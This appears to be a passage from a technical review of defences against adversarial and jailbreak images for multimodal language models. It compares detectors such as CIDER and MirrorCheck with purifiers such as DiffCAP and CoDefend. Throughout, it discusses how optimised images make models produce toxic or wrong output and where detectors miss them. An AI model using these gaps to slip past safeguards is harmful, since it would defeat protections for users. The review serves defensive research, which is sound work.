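More likely, the 95% applies to a different kind of input. Xu and colleagues calibrated the threshold on harmful requests, not on ordinary questions like those in MM-Vet. They also used photos from ImageNet, whereas MM-Vet includes memes, handwritten sums and three chest X-rays. Their results don't separate the effect of the questions from that of the pictures, but pairing the MM-Vet pictures with harmful requests would.

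Detectors for text jailbreaks have the same problem. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds that allowed 5% false positives on curated harmless instructions, then applied them to prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, flagged between 12% and 27% of the harmless prompts, depending on the language model. Recalibrating on real prompts controlled false alarms better, but at the new threshold detectors missed most attacks of certain types, even some with a high AUROC. The published figures don't show how much of CIDER's 80% detection rate would remain after a similar recalibration.

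### How many alarms would be real?

Even a true 5% false positive rate would cause trouble in a service where attacks are rare. The share of alarms that are real, called precision, depends on the detection rate D, the false positive rate F and the share of inputs that are attacks, π:

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

In the earlier example, one input in 1,000 is an attack, and the detector catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, it would raise 5,075 alarms, of which 80 would be real, a precision of about 1.6%. The service would refuse about 62 harmless requests for every attack it caught. The table shows how precision changes with the attack rate and the false positive rate when the detection rate stays at 80%.

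| Share of inputs that are attacks | 1% false positives | 5% false positives | 30% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 0.16% | 0.03% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.4% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 45% | 14% | 2.6% |

The 30% column is closest to what the MM-Vet results suggest. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, a 30% false positive rate means about 375 wrongful refusals per attack caught. For half of its alarms to be real attacks at that attack rate, CIDER would need a false positive rate of 0.08%. At a 5% false positive rate, catching the remaining 20% of attacks would raise precision only from 1.6% to 2%.

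In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) measured the same effect in detectors that look for signs of an attack in an AI agent's record of tool use. One detector had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but when 2% of sessions were attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

How much precision a service needs depends on what happens after an alarm. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a callback before a large bank transfer, which may justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls would. It also recommends checking only at high-value decision points, where attacks make up a larger share of the inputs. CIDER refuses whenever it raises an alarm, so a false alarm leaves someone with a harmless question about a holiday photo without an answer.

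A service could follow this advice by running CIDER only on requests that a text filter has already flagged as suspicious. Its inputs would then also be more like the harmful requests used to set its threshold. However, every attack in Xu and colleagues' tests stated its harmful request in plain text, so the text filter might catch many of them by itself.

### Does the denoiser have to be a diffusion model?

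Xu and colleagues also replaced the diffusion model with a non-local-means filter, a classical method that smooths a picture by averaging similar patches. The filter requires no training, so it uses no learned model of natural pictures.

| Model | Diffusion: attack success | Diffusion: MM-Vet score | Filter: attack success | Filter: MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.00% | 19.1 | 8.12% | 18.9 |
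| Qwen-VL | 1.09% | 29.2 | 0.78% | 27.6 |
| InstructBLIP | 2.34% | 12.7 | 2.56% | 11.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 9.22% | 13.0 | 9.06% | 11.2 |
| Average | 3.16% | 18.5 | 5.13% | 17.2 |

The whole difference in average attack success comes from LLaVA-1.5. On the other three models, the filter averages 4.13% and the diffusion model 4.22%. With 640 pairs, the 8.12% on LLaVA-1.5 is 52 successful attacks, which could all involve a single image. The diffusion model is more consistently ahead on MM-Vet, where it scored higher with all four models. Xu and colleagues attribute this to its ability to preserve important detail while removing noise. But the margins are 0.2 to 1.8 points, much smaller than the loss CIDER causes with either denoiser.

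The filter's success suggests that smoothing away fine pixel patterns is enough to lower the similarity for most of these images. Detection doesn't require pulling a strange picture towards the normal ones a diffusion model has learned, because an untrained filter can't do that. Diffusion might still matter for attacks that survive simple smoothing, but Xu and colleagues' comparison didn't include any images designed to survive it.

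## Can the image be regenerated from the model's own description, or the outputs compared instead?

CIDER doesn't query the model it protects, so it can't detect whether an image has changed the model's behaviour. Other detectors use the model's output. One approach is to generate a new image from the model's description of the original and compare the two images. Another is to give the model the image before and after cleaning and check whether its answer changes.

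### How MirrorCheck works

Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024), in *MirrorCheck*, describe a detector that redraws the picture. The protected model first writes a caption for the incoming picture x. A text-to-image diffusion model then draws a new picture x′ from the caption alone. Finally, an image encoder such as CLIP embeds both pictures, and the detector raises the alarm if

cos(e(x), e(x′)) < τ

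where e(x) is the embedding of x and τ is the threshold.

Suppose an attacker alters a photo of a dog on a beach so that the model describes it as a plate of pasta. The generator then draws pasta, and the similarity between its image and the photo is low. If nobody has tampered with the photo, the generator draws a different dog on a different beach. The two images wouldn't match pixel by pixel, but their embeddings should still be close.

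Fares and colleagues compare MirrorCheck to an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a short code and rebuilds the input from it. A poor reconstruction is a known sign of an unusual input. In MirrorCheck the code is a text caption, so the attacker's pixel pattern can affect the generator only through the caption.

The idea is older than multimodal chatbots. *Constructive Noise Defeats Adversarial Noise* (Shen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier detector, CNet, which generates an image from the label that an image classifier predicts. CNet needs its own generator, trained with the classifier's training data, while MirrorCheck uses ready-made generators.

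Comparing the image directly with the caption would be simpler. Fares and colleagues decided against this because models that match images with text often ignore word order, so they may not distinguish a dog chasing a man from a man chasing a dog. In their tests, using CLIP to compare each image with the model's response classified only 51 to 62% of images correctly. Half the images were attacked, so guessing would give 50%.

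MirrorCheck still depends on an encoder that the attack hasn't affected in the same way as the model. In one test on the model UniDiffuser, clean photos had an average similarity of 0.75 to their redrawn versions, measured with the CLIP encoder ViT-B/32. Attacked photos scored higher, at 0.81, probably because the attack had moved their embeddings in this encoder towards the picture the attacker wanted. The caption described that picture and the generator drew it, so the attacked photo and its redrawn version had similar embeddings. With this encoder alone, MirrorCheck caught 37% of attacks and flagged 64% of clean photos.

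Fares and colleagues therefore average the similarity over several encoders. A second version of the detector picks the generator and encoders at random and slightly alters the encoders' weights each time, to hinder attackers who know the defence.

### The authors' tests

Each test used 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images. The main attack, AttackVLM, altered photos from ImageNet so that the model would produce an unrelated caption, chosen at random from COCO, another photo collection. One variant used images made on a different model, and the other refined them by querying the target model. Two other attacks, Attack-Bard and Attack-MMFM, were designed only to make the output wrong. The generators were UniDiffuser, ControlNet and two versions of Stable Diffusion. Most of the encoders were versions of CLIP.

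Fares and colleagues compared MirrorCheck with ten other methods, including CIDER, JailGuard and DPS. They adapted DPS to check whether cropping the picture changes the model's response. The table shows the percentage of images each detector classified correctly.

| Model | Attack | MirrorCheck, fixed | MirrorCheck, random | CIDER | JailGuard | DPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | AttackVLM, transfer | 96 | 95 | 84 | 81 | 83 |
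| BLIP | AttackVLM, transfer | 90 | 93 | 81 | 79 | 81 |
| BLIP-2 | AttackVLM, transfer | 93 | 94 | 84 | 82 | 86 |
| Img2Prompt | AttackVLM, transfer | 79 | 90 | 83 | 83 | 86 |
| LLaVA | Attack-MMFM | 82 | 85 | 83 | 85 | 85 |
| OpenFlamingo | Attack-MMFM | 81 | 81 | 84 | 87 | 86 |
| MiniGPT-4 | AttackVLM, transfer | 66 | 67 | 85 | 85 | 85 |

Fares and colleagues write that MirrorCheck consistently outperforms the alternatives, but it only ties with three of them on LLaVA, trails on OpenFlamingo, and is 18 points behind on MiniGPT-4. The comparison also favours the random version, which they tried with 15 combinations of noise level and number of encoders. In ten of their twelve comparisons, the figure they report for it equals the best of the 15 results. On LLaVA, those results ranged from 73 to 85%.

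MirrorCheck did worst where the attack changed the similarity least. In one configuration, the average similarity fell from 0.72 on clean images to 0.50 on attacked ones for UniDiffuser, but only from 0.65 to 0.57 for MiniGPT-4. Perhaps MiniGPT-4's descriptions remained partly correct under attack, leaving MirrorCheck little to detect.

The false positive rates are high for a filter that would check every upload. With five CLIP encoders averaged, the fixed version caught 87% of the transfer attacks on UniDiffuser and flagged 13% of clean photos. On Img2Prompt, it caught 83% and flagged 17%. If one image in 1,000 were an attack, the UniDiffuser rates would produce about 149 false alarms for every attack caught. Fares and colleagues also set the threshold by comparing clean images with attacked ones, so a defender would need examples of the attack in advance, whereas CIDER's threshold can be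 set with clean images alone.

### Would it notice a jailbreak image?

All of these attacks make a model misdescribe an image or, in some further tests on image classifiers, misclassify it. None of them is a jailbreak, in which the attacker wants harmful output such as bomb-making instructions and does not need the model to misdescribe the image.

MirrorCheck can miss a jailbreak image if the model still captions it correctly. For example, an attacker might start with a photo of a panda and optimise it to produce harmful answers, but not a wrong caption. If the model still describes the picture as a panda, the generator draws a panda and MirrorCheck lets the image through. Fares and colleagues argue that an attacker faces a contradiction, because a malicious caption requires a large change in meaning while high similarity requires a small one. This is a good argument about attacks that change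 the caption, but a jailbreak attacker can leave it unchanged.

Some jailbreak images may alter the caption anyway. Qi and colleagues optimised theirs to make the model produce derogatory sentences without any user request, so the same abuse might appear in the model's caption. The generator would then draw something quite unlike a panda. Researchers could easily check this by asking the attacked models to caption those images.

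A defender could also skip the caption and generate an image from the model's answer to the user. If an adversarial image of a panda made the model write malware instructions, the generated image wouldn't resemble a panda, and the defense would flag the input. But it would also flag many inputs with harmless answers. If someone uploads a photo of a puppy and asks for a name, and the model suggests "Luna", the generator may well draw the moon instead of a puppy.

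### Comparing the outputs before and after cleaning

A more direct test for a jailbreak is to send the same request twice, once with the original picture and once with a denoised copy. If the model complies the first time and refuses the second, the original picture probably caused it to comply.

Comparing the model's answers to the original and denoised images works only if denoising disables the attack. Qi and colleagues found that purification largely disabled attacks on MiniGPT-4, but Xu and colleagues found that many harmful requests still succeeded with denoised images. In those cases both answers would be harmful, so comparing them would show little difference, though CIDER could still detect the attack.

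No published detector seems to clearly compare a multimodal model's captions or answers before and after diffusion denoising. The closest candidate is DiffPure as used by Fares and colleagues, who report 62 to 83% accuracy for it as a detector in their comparison. DiffPure only cleans images, and they don't explain how they used it to detect attacks. They may have compared captions.

Other diffusion-based detectors compare images instead of outputs. *DiffDefense* (2023) reports that a diffusion model reconstructed clean images more accurately than attacked ones, and that the reconstruction error gave an AUROC of at least 0.99 on five attacks against image classifiers. The diffusion model and the classifier were trained on the same data, which helps explain the clean separation. A deployed chatbot would lack that advantage because its users can upload any image. *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned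 in Diffusion Model Manifolds* (2024) also passes images through a diffusion model, then detects attacks by distinguishing the transformed versions of clean images from those of attacked ones.

The evidence on comparing outputs therefore comes from simpler changes to the picture. Fares and colleagues adapted feature squeezing, an older defence that applies basic filters, to compare captions before and after filtering. It reached only 51 to 65% accuracy. JailGuard and DPS, which also compare responses, did much better in the same tests, so performance depends a good deal on how the detector alters the picture and measures the change.

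*VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) makes the comparison in two stages to save time. The first stage makes ten altered copies of the image using large crops, masked pixels, blur and JPEG compression. It embeds them with the model's own vision encoder and compares their embeddings with the original's. If the average similarity reaches a threshold, set so that 95% of clean images pass, the model answers as usual.

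For the remaining images, the model captions the original and all ten copies, which takes 11 queries. A text encoder then measures how similar each caption is to every other, and the detector compares the resulting profiles. Suppose there are only three captions, two about a stop sign and one about a cat. The stop sign captions have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.2 to the cat caption. After dividing each caption's similarities by their total, the profiles are:

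| Caption | Share with cat | Share with first stop sign | Share with second stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| First stop sign | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Second stop sign | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.48 |

The detector measures the difference between two profiles, P and Q, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P·log(P/Q). The divergence is 0.005 between the two stop sign captions but 1.11 between the cat caption and the first stop sign caption, so one odd caption stands out. If any pair's divergence exceeds a second threshold, a language model combines the captions into one description.

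The second stage clears only about 1% more of the clean images, so around 4% still reach the final step. Kadvil and colleagues designed VALD for attacks that cause incorrect image descriptions, and they explicitly exclude jailbreaks.

Comparing outputs has a longer history with image classifiers. Shen and colleagues' detector, Falcon, adds noise shaped to avoid the regions of an image that matter most for the correct label, then checks whether the predicted label or its confidence changes. In one example, a wide range of noise strengths changed the label of an attacked photo but left the clean version labeled "soccer". Falcon detected about 80% of attacks with a 5% false positive rate on six commercial image-recognition services, using two queries per image.

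Falcon works because these attacks make the smallest change that produces a wrong label, leaving the image close to the boundary between two labels. Jailbreak attackers have less reason to stop at the boundary. Niu and colleagues found that their attacks succeeded more often as the target opening became more likely, so attackers benefit from continuing to optimise. An image optimised well past the point where the model stops refusing may tolerate a lot of noise before the model's answer changes.

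How the detector measures the change also matters. In *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, Kim, Kim and Woo (2026) smoothed images with a small median filter and measured how much a deepfake classifier's output changed. In a pilot with one classifier, the raw score shifted by an average of 31 on attacked images and 0.85 on real ones. The average shift in the classifier's probability on attacked images was only 0.30, because the probability was already almost at its limit. A detector that compares only a chatbot's final text could similarly miss a large change in how close the model came to refusing.

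Some detectors compare different models' outputs for the same picture. In *Robust image classification with multi-modal large language models*, Villani, Maljkovic and colleagues (2025) withhold a classifier's answer when CLIP picks a different label. Open-ended text is harder to compare than labels. Fares and colleagues flagged images on which five multimodal models gave very different responses, but accuracy was only 57 to 70%.

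### Costs and false alarms

| Signal | What the detector needs | Extra calls to the protected model | Harmless inputs likely to upset it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text–image similarity (CIDER) | Denoiser, matched text and image encoders, user's text | None | Unusual pictures, questions that depend on fine detail |
| Image–image similarity (MirrorCheck) | Text-to-image model, image encoders | One, for the caption | Charts, documents, crowded scenes |
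| Output change | Denoiser or filter, a way to compare outputs | One per altered copy | Small print, compressed photos, borderline requests |

MirrorCheck makes few calls to the protected model but is slow. Fares and colleagues measured about 15 seconds per image on one graphics card: 0.2 seconds for captioning, 5 for generating the new image and 10 for comparison. CIDER added about one second in the tests in its own paper. Fares and colleagues say that using 10 denoising steps instead of 50 reduces MirrorCheck's total to 1.2 seconds, with slightly worse detection. Captioning and the faster generation alone would take 1.2 seconds, so this figure seems to leave out the comparison.

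The computation needed to compare outputs depends on how often the detector needs extra answers. JailGuard requests eight answers for every input. VALD needs 11 queries for images that fail its first stage and one for the rest. If 5% of clean images fail that stage, VALD averages 1.5 queries per clean image.

Charts and documents are a problem for MirrorCheck. If a caption reads "a bar chart of unemployment by region", the redrawn chart would have made-up bars and probably made-up labels. It could still pass if the encoder responds mainly to both pictures being bar charts. A caption for a scanned contract or a crowded market leaves out even more. Longer captions help only up to a point, because the Stable Diffusion model in these tests accepts at most 77 tokens of text.

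Fares and colleagues tested only standard photo collections, so their false positive rates don't cover such pictures. Even some photos were hard to redraw. For UniDiffuser, clean photos had an average similarity of 0.72 with one encoder, but the lowest was 0.24, well below the average of 0.41 for attacked photos.

CIDER doesn't have to reproduce the picture, but it relies on a single similarity measure, which an attacker may be able to keep within the normal range. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) warn in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* that attacks can leave image–text similarity looking plausible. They compare the image with many general prompts and check how stable the results are under small changes to the image. Using many prompts would make the detector less dependent on the wording of one user's question.

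Comparing outputs avoids the drawing problem, but any cleaning that blurs small print could change the answer to "What is the total on this receipt?" Ordinary compression can also make detection less accurate. In another of Kim and colleagues' experiments, a detector measured how eight deepfake classifiers responded to cropping. Its false positive rate was 6.7% on images with an estimated JPEG quality of at least 90, but 87.2% on those below 50. With the best of six classifiers, the median filter separated attacked from clean images with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.98, but for face swaps the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.68 after JPEG compression at quality 80. Messaging apps have already compressed many of the photos that people send to chatbots.

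Harmless requests that sound dangerous probably also cause false alarms. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, give the example of asking how to make a bomb-shaped cake, and rate JailGuard as not robust to such prompts. A model unsure about the cake might give a recipe with one copy of the picture and refuse with the next, the same pattern a successful jailbreak would produce.

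## Is it better to clean the image and answer than to refuse?

A service that cleans every image before answering doesn't try to detect attacks, so it never refuses a user because of a false alarm. A harmless photo may lose some texture or fine print, but the person who sent it still gets an answer. CIDER's false alarms lead to refusals, which lower the protected models' scores on everyday questions by about 30%. But cleaning still lets the harmful request reach the model, which then has to refuse it without help.

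### What survives the cleaning

Xu and colleagues tested a compromise called CIDER-de. It flags pictures as CIDER does, but the model answers from the denoised picture instead of giving a stock refusal. The models did almost as well on everyday questions as without a defence, but they lost most of CIDER's protection.

The denoiser may have left part of the attack in place, or the models might have complied with the requests whatever picture came with them. LLaVA-1.5 complied about as often with a blank image as with the optimised ones, so even perfect cleaning would hardly have reduced its compliance. CIDER could still protect it, because a refusal blocks the request along with the picture. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by pairing the same requests with the unattacked photos.

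Qi and colleagues had better results when they purified their own images with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table shows the percentage of MiniGPT-4's outputs with at least one toxic attribute, which was 34.8% with a harmless picture.

| Limit on pixel changes | Not purified | Noise weight 0.25 | Noise weight 0.5 | Noise weight 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 53.6 | 49.8 | 37.5 | 48.1 |
| 32/255 | 59.4 | 48.8 | 32.7 | 36.1 |
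| 64/255 | 67.2 | 29.9 | 37.1 | 39.3 |
| None | 66.0 | 33.8 | 32.8 | 31.0 |

The images with the tightest limits kept much of their effect at the lightest noise weight. Each row comes from a single image, so some of this pattern may be due to chance.

For the 16/255 image, the lightest purification removed much of the effect the attacker aimed for, but the model's outputs were still cruder than usual. The attacker had optimised the images on derogatory sentences, so attacks on identity groups are the most direct trace of the attack. These fell from 8.4% of outputs to 4.0%, compared with 2.7% for a harmless picture. Profanity didn't fall, at 36.6% before purification and 36.8% after, compared with 25.1% for a harmless picture.

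Qi and colleagues also point out that purification protects a model only when someone other than the attacker runs it. An attacker who downloads an open model can leave the purifier out. The same is true of CIDER and every other detector placed in front of a model.

### Training the model to tolerate leftover noise

*Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* suggests that the leftover effect comes from ordinary noise. The researchers added faint random noise to harmless pictures, with a standard deviation of about a tenth of the full colour range, and gave three models the same kind of toxicity test. The share of toxic outputs rose from 34.8% to 44.1% on MiniGPT-4, from 50.5% to 57.2% on InternVL2 and from 57.7% to 60.1% on LLaVA-1.5. The models' scores on MM-Vet's everyday questions fell by 5 to 10%. Newer models had the same weakness, and with stronger noise, Qwen2.5-VL's toxic share rose from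 36.8% to 46.1%.

The researchers then purified Qi and colleagues' images and subtracted the original panda photo, leaving only the remaining changes. They tested whether these changes followed a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve of random noise, partly by calculating the kurtosis:

kurtosis = E[((X − μ)/σ)⁴]

X is a pixel's remaining change, μ is the average change and σ is the standard deviation. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, and the researchers accepted values between 3 and 6 if the rest of the distribution also closely matched a Gaussian. Purification with 50 to 150 steps of noise generally met this standard.

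This is weak evidence that the attack had become random, because kurtosis does not depend on where the changes are. Shuffling all the pixels of an attack pattern would leave its kurtosis unchanged. The toxicity results are more convincing. After 50 steps, the strength of the original attack no longer mattered. The images with limits of 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255 gave toxic shares of 45.0%, 45.5% and 44.5%, almost the same as a harmless picture with random noise.

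The leftover noise may come partly from the denoiser. On the usual schedule, 150 steps correspond to a noise weight of about 0.46, close to Qi and colleagues' middle setting. In the later study, the toxic shares after 150 steps were 37.7%, 42.3% and 44.1%, whereas Qi and colleagues got 37.5%, 32.7% and 37.1% from the same images with Stable Diffusion. The later study used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet that works only at 256 by 256 pixels, so every picture had to be resized before and after cleaning, which the researchers acknowledge can introduce flaws.

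Their solution, DiffPure-VLM, combines light purification with a model trained to tolerate noise. They fine-tuned each model on their Robust-VLGuard dataset, which contains 2,000 safety examples and 4,467 ordinary tasks. In half of the safety examples, the request is unrelated to the picture, as in most attacks with optimised images. During training, they added random noise to 70% of the pictures. The training mainly adjusted the image encoder and took about three hours on one graphics card.

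The table shows toxic shares in percent, for attacks with a limit of 32/255.

| Model | Harmless picture, before fine-tuning | Harmless picture, after | Attacked picture, after | Attacked and purified, 50 steps | Attacked and purified, 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 | 50.5 | 29.9 | 70.6 | 33.4 | 32.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 57.7 | 43.6 | 62.5 | 43.9 | 42.5 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 34.8 | 16.0 | 53.7 | 13.6 | 11.9 |

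Fine-tuning made the models less toxic when shown harmless images but left them vulnerable to adversarially optimised ones. Purification then removed nearly all of the attack's effect. Stronger attacks needed more purification, and at a perturbation limit of 64/255, InternVL2 was still at 35.7% after 100 steps.

Fine-tuning alone lowered MM-Vet scores slightly, from 59.9 to 56.2 on InternVL2 and from 33.0 to 30.3 on LLaVA-1.5, and barely changed them on MiniGPT-4. But the researchers ran MM-Vet only on clean and noisy images, not purified ones, so these scores don't show the effect of any detail the purifier destroys. They report no running time, and they didn't optimise any attack through the purifier. Their "attack success rate" also counts toxic continuations of provocative text, so it could fall because a model swears less, even if the model still explains how to commit fraud.

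### Adding noise until the embedding settles

DiffPure-VLM uses the same amount of noise for every picture, which may be too little for one attack and needlessly destructive for another. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes DiffCAP, which chooses the amount for each picture. It adds a little noise, embeds the result with a CLIP encoder, and calculates the cosine similarity with the previous embedding. It repeats this until the similarity reaches a threshold, then uses a diffusion model to remove all the noise.

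Suppose the first dose of noise gives a similarity of 0.90, the second 0.94 and the third 0.97. With Fu and colleagues' threshold of 0.96, DiffCAP stops adding noise after the third dose. The idea is that an attacked picture's embedding shifts a lot while the noise breaks up the attack, then changes little once the attack is gone.

To set the threshold, Fu and colleagues added noise to clean pictures and attacked copies until the similarities between successive noise levels had the same distribution in both groups. They then used the clean group's average similarity as the threshold. A defender therefore needs sample attacks, but not a different threshold for each task.

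DiffCAP's stopping rule could fail if an attacked picture's embedding is falsely stable under light noise, as some research on CLIP suggests. It would then stop after adding noise once or twice, leaving the attack intact. Fu and colleagues set a minimum amount of noise when they tested attacks stronger than 4/255. A real service wouldn't know an attack's strength in advance, so it would have to apply that minimum to every picture.

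### What DiffCAP's guarantee covers

Fu and colleagues prove that enough noise restores an attacked picture's original label. They treat the encoder as a classifier that picks the best-matching label from a fixed list. They assume that dimming or brightening the whole picture doesn't change its choice. They also assume that when random noise is added to the clean picture, the right label comes up with probability at least p₁ and any other label with probability at most p₂, where p₁ is larger than p₂. The attacked picture's most likely label is then the right one whenever

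√((1 − α(t))/α(t)) > 2‖δ‖ / (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

The left side is the strength of the noise relative to the picture. On the right, ‖δ‖ is the size of the attacker's change, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations. Defending against a larger change takes more noise, and defending a picture that the encoder recognises easily takes less.

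The required noise is very large even for a faint attack. Suppose an attacker changes every value in a 224 by 224 colour picture by 2/255. On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, ‖δ‖ is then about 6.1. If p₁ is 0.8 and p₂ is 0.1, the ratio on the left must exceed 5.7, so the picture has a weight of 0.17 and the noise 0.99. Fu and colleagues' schedule reaches those weights at t = 0.59. In their experiments, DiffCAP usually stopped well before t = 0.075, the setting they used for the older method, DiffPure.

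The assumption about p₁ and p₂ is also very strong, because it must hold at every noise level up to t = 1, where almost nothing of the picture remains. The guarantee covers only the label of the noisy picture, before the diffusion model restores it, so it doesn't cover a caption or a refusal.

A second theorem supports the stopping rule by showing that, if the encoder responds smoothly, the embedding's expected change with each addition of noise has an upper bound that shrinks as noise builds up. But this applies to both clean and attacked images, so an embedding that has nearly stopped changing doesn't prove that the attack is gone. The case for DiffCAP therefore depends on its test results.

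### DiffCAP's jailbreak test

Fu and colleagues ran one small jailbreak test. They used Qi and colleagues' attack with a limit of 16/255 on MiniGPT-4 and counted harmful answers to 40 harmful instructions:

| Subject of the request | Clean picture | Attacked picture | Attacked picture with DiffCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on identity groups | 3 of 11 | 6 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| Disinformation | 6 of 13 | 7 of 13 | 5 of 13 |
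| Violence and crime | 6 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 5 of 13 |
| Malice towards humanity | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| All | 16 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 14 of 40 |

Fu and colleagues report 24 harmful answers for the attacked picture, but their four categories add up to 27, so the attack added either 8 or 11 to the 16 that MiniGPT-4 gave with a clean picture. DiffCAP removed the increase on either count, bringing the total down to 14. That is too close to 16 to suggest that cleaning made the model safer than it was with a clean picture. MiniGPT-4 still gave harmful answers to 35% of the instructions after cleaning, so the test mainly confirms that cleaning can't fix a model that often complies anyway. The attacker in this test didn't adapt to DiffCAP.

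### Learning from attacked and clean pairs

Zhu, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *CODEFEND*, train the diffusion model on attacks directly. They start with InstructPix2Pix, an image editor that follows written instructions, and fine-tune it on pairs of attacked and clean pictures with an instruction to remove the adversarial noise. The training minimises

E‖ε − U(z, t, E(x′), c)‖²

where z is a compressed version of the clean picture with noise ε added, x′ is the attacked picture, E(x′) is its compressed version, and c is the instruction. The network U learns to predict the noise, using the attacked picture as a guide to what the clean one should look like.

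This method gives the network the attacked image without the noise that ordinary purification adds to mask the attack, so the network has to learn which parts to ignore. That should preserve more detail, but it may also make the defense easier for an informed attacker to bypass, since no random noise obscures a pattern designed to get through.

CoDefend also has a language model write a protective prefix for the user's question. Zhu and colleagues describe jailbreaks as one of the threats, but they tested only attacks that cause wrong captions or answers.

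### Results on wrong captions and answers

Fu and colleagues tested DiffCAP much more thoroughly on this kind of attack, using 500 pictures per task and two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo. The table gives LLaVA-1.5's results with and without an attack limited to 4/255. The caption score, CIDEr, measures agreement with human captions and is unrelated to the CIDER detector. VQAv2 contains general questions about pictures, and TextVQA contains questions that require reading text in the pictures.

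| Defence | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, attacked | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| DiffPure | 106.5 | 105.0 | 67.3% | 66.0% | 20.9% | 22.2% |
| DiffCAP | 120.4 | 116.9 | 70.3% | 68.5% | 28.3% | 28.9% |

DiffPure and DiffCAP both nearly eliminated the difference in accuracy between clean and attacked pictures. The remaining loss comes from the cleaning itself and is largest where small details matter. On clean pictures, DiffPure reduced LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by about 10% on general questions and 44% on questions about text. DiffCAP reduced it by 6% and 24%.

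In these tests the attacker used the model's gradients but didn't know about the purifier. Fu and colleagues also tested an attacker who did know about it, with a looser limit of 8/255 and 100 pictures per task. This attacker used a simple approximation of the purifier's gradient and, in one version, averaged over three random runs. Against the averaging version, LLaVA-1.5 scored 66.9% on VQAv2, compared with 69.9% for DiffCAP on clean pictures. The largest proportional drop was 19%, when OpenFlamingo's score on one set of captions fell from 62.7 to 50.6 against the version without averaging.

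These results are encouraging, but the attack may have been poorly optimised. Averaging over random runs should help an attacker cope with a randomised defence, but it weakened the attack on OpenFlamingo's captions. Attacks that used similar approximations made DiffPure look stronger on image classifiers than it was. Fu and colleagues didn't repeat the informed attack with jailbreak images.

Zhu and colleagues tested CoDefend on BLIP, BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4. Attacks designed to produce a chosen caption succeeded 74 to 100% of the time without a defence, and never with CoDefend or DiffPure, so the two defences differed only in how well the model understood the cleaned pictures. In one comparison, they trained CoDefend's purifier on only one type of attack, BARD. On new BARD images, BLIP-2 answered 23% of questions correctly without a defence, 53% with DiffPure, 64% with CoDefend's purifier,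 and 65% with the purifier and prefix together. There were 121 images, so the difference between the last two figures is one answer.

The purifier generally worked against attacks that weren't in its training data, but the prefix was less reliable. Adding the prefix lowered BLIP's accuracy from 89% to 83% against one unfamiliar attack and from 59% to 50% against another, which cancelled the purifier's whole gain. On clean images, CoDefend lowered LLaVA-1.5's caption quality by 4%, compared with 16.5% for DiffPure. None of the attackers knew about the defence.

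### Cleaning, refusing or both

Cleaning takes about as long as detection. In DiffCAP's own tests, it added 1.1 seconds per picture on a data-centre graphics card, compared with about 2.3 for DiffPure and 1.02 for CIDER. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that CoDefend adds a noticeable delay but don't measure it.

The choice between cleaning and refusing depends more on the false positive rate and on how the model behaves with a clean picture. The table below assumes that refusing a harmless question loses all the marks and that cleaning loses 10%, as DiffPure did on VQAv2. It also assumes that a detector catches 80% of attacks, and that attacks succeed 60% of the time without a defence and 35% after cleaning, the overall rates reported in DiffCAP's test on MiniGPT-4. These figures come from different experiments, so the table is only an illustration.

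| Policy | Marks lost, 5% false positives | Marks lost, 30% false positives | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse flagged pictures | 5% | 30% | 12% |
| Clean flagged pictures, then answer | 0.5% | 3% | 40% |
| Clean every picture, then answer | 10% | 10% | 35% |

If the false positive rate is 5%, refusing flagged pictures hurts harmless users less than cleaning every picture, and it stops more attacks. Cleaning everything is better for users only when false alarms are common, as they seem to have been for CIDER on MM-Vet. Even then, the 44% loss on questions about text would be worse than a 30% refusal rate. Cleaning only the flagged pictures hurts harmless users least by far, but it lets through more than three times as many attacks as refusing does. CIDER-de has the same trade-off.

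A service could instead refuse when a flagged image shows a large similarity drop and clean the image when the drop is moderate. Xu and colleagues suggest something similar, with several thresholds for different types of content, but leave it for future work.

Cleaning would be more attractive for a model that reliably refuses harmful requests when they come with ordinary pictures. Qi and colleagues also attacked a version of LLaVA built on Llama 2, which had stronger safety training than MiniGPT-4's language model. Without an attack, only 9.2% of its outputs were toxic, but an optimised image raised this to 52.3%. A purifier that fully removed the attack would prevent most of those toxic outputs without refusing anyone. However, Qi and colleagues tested purification only on MiniGPT-4.

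## Which jailbreak images does it miss when others test it?

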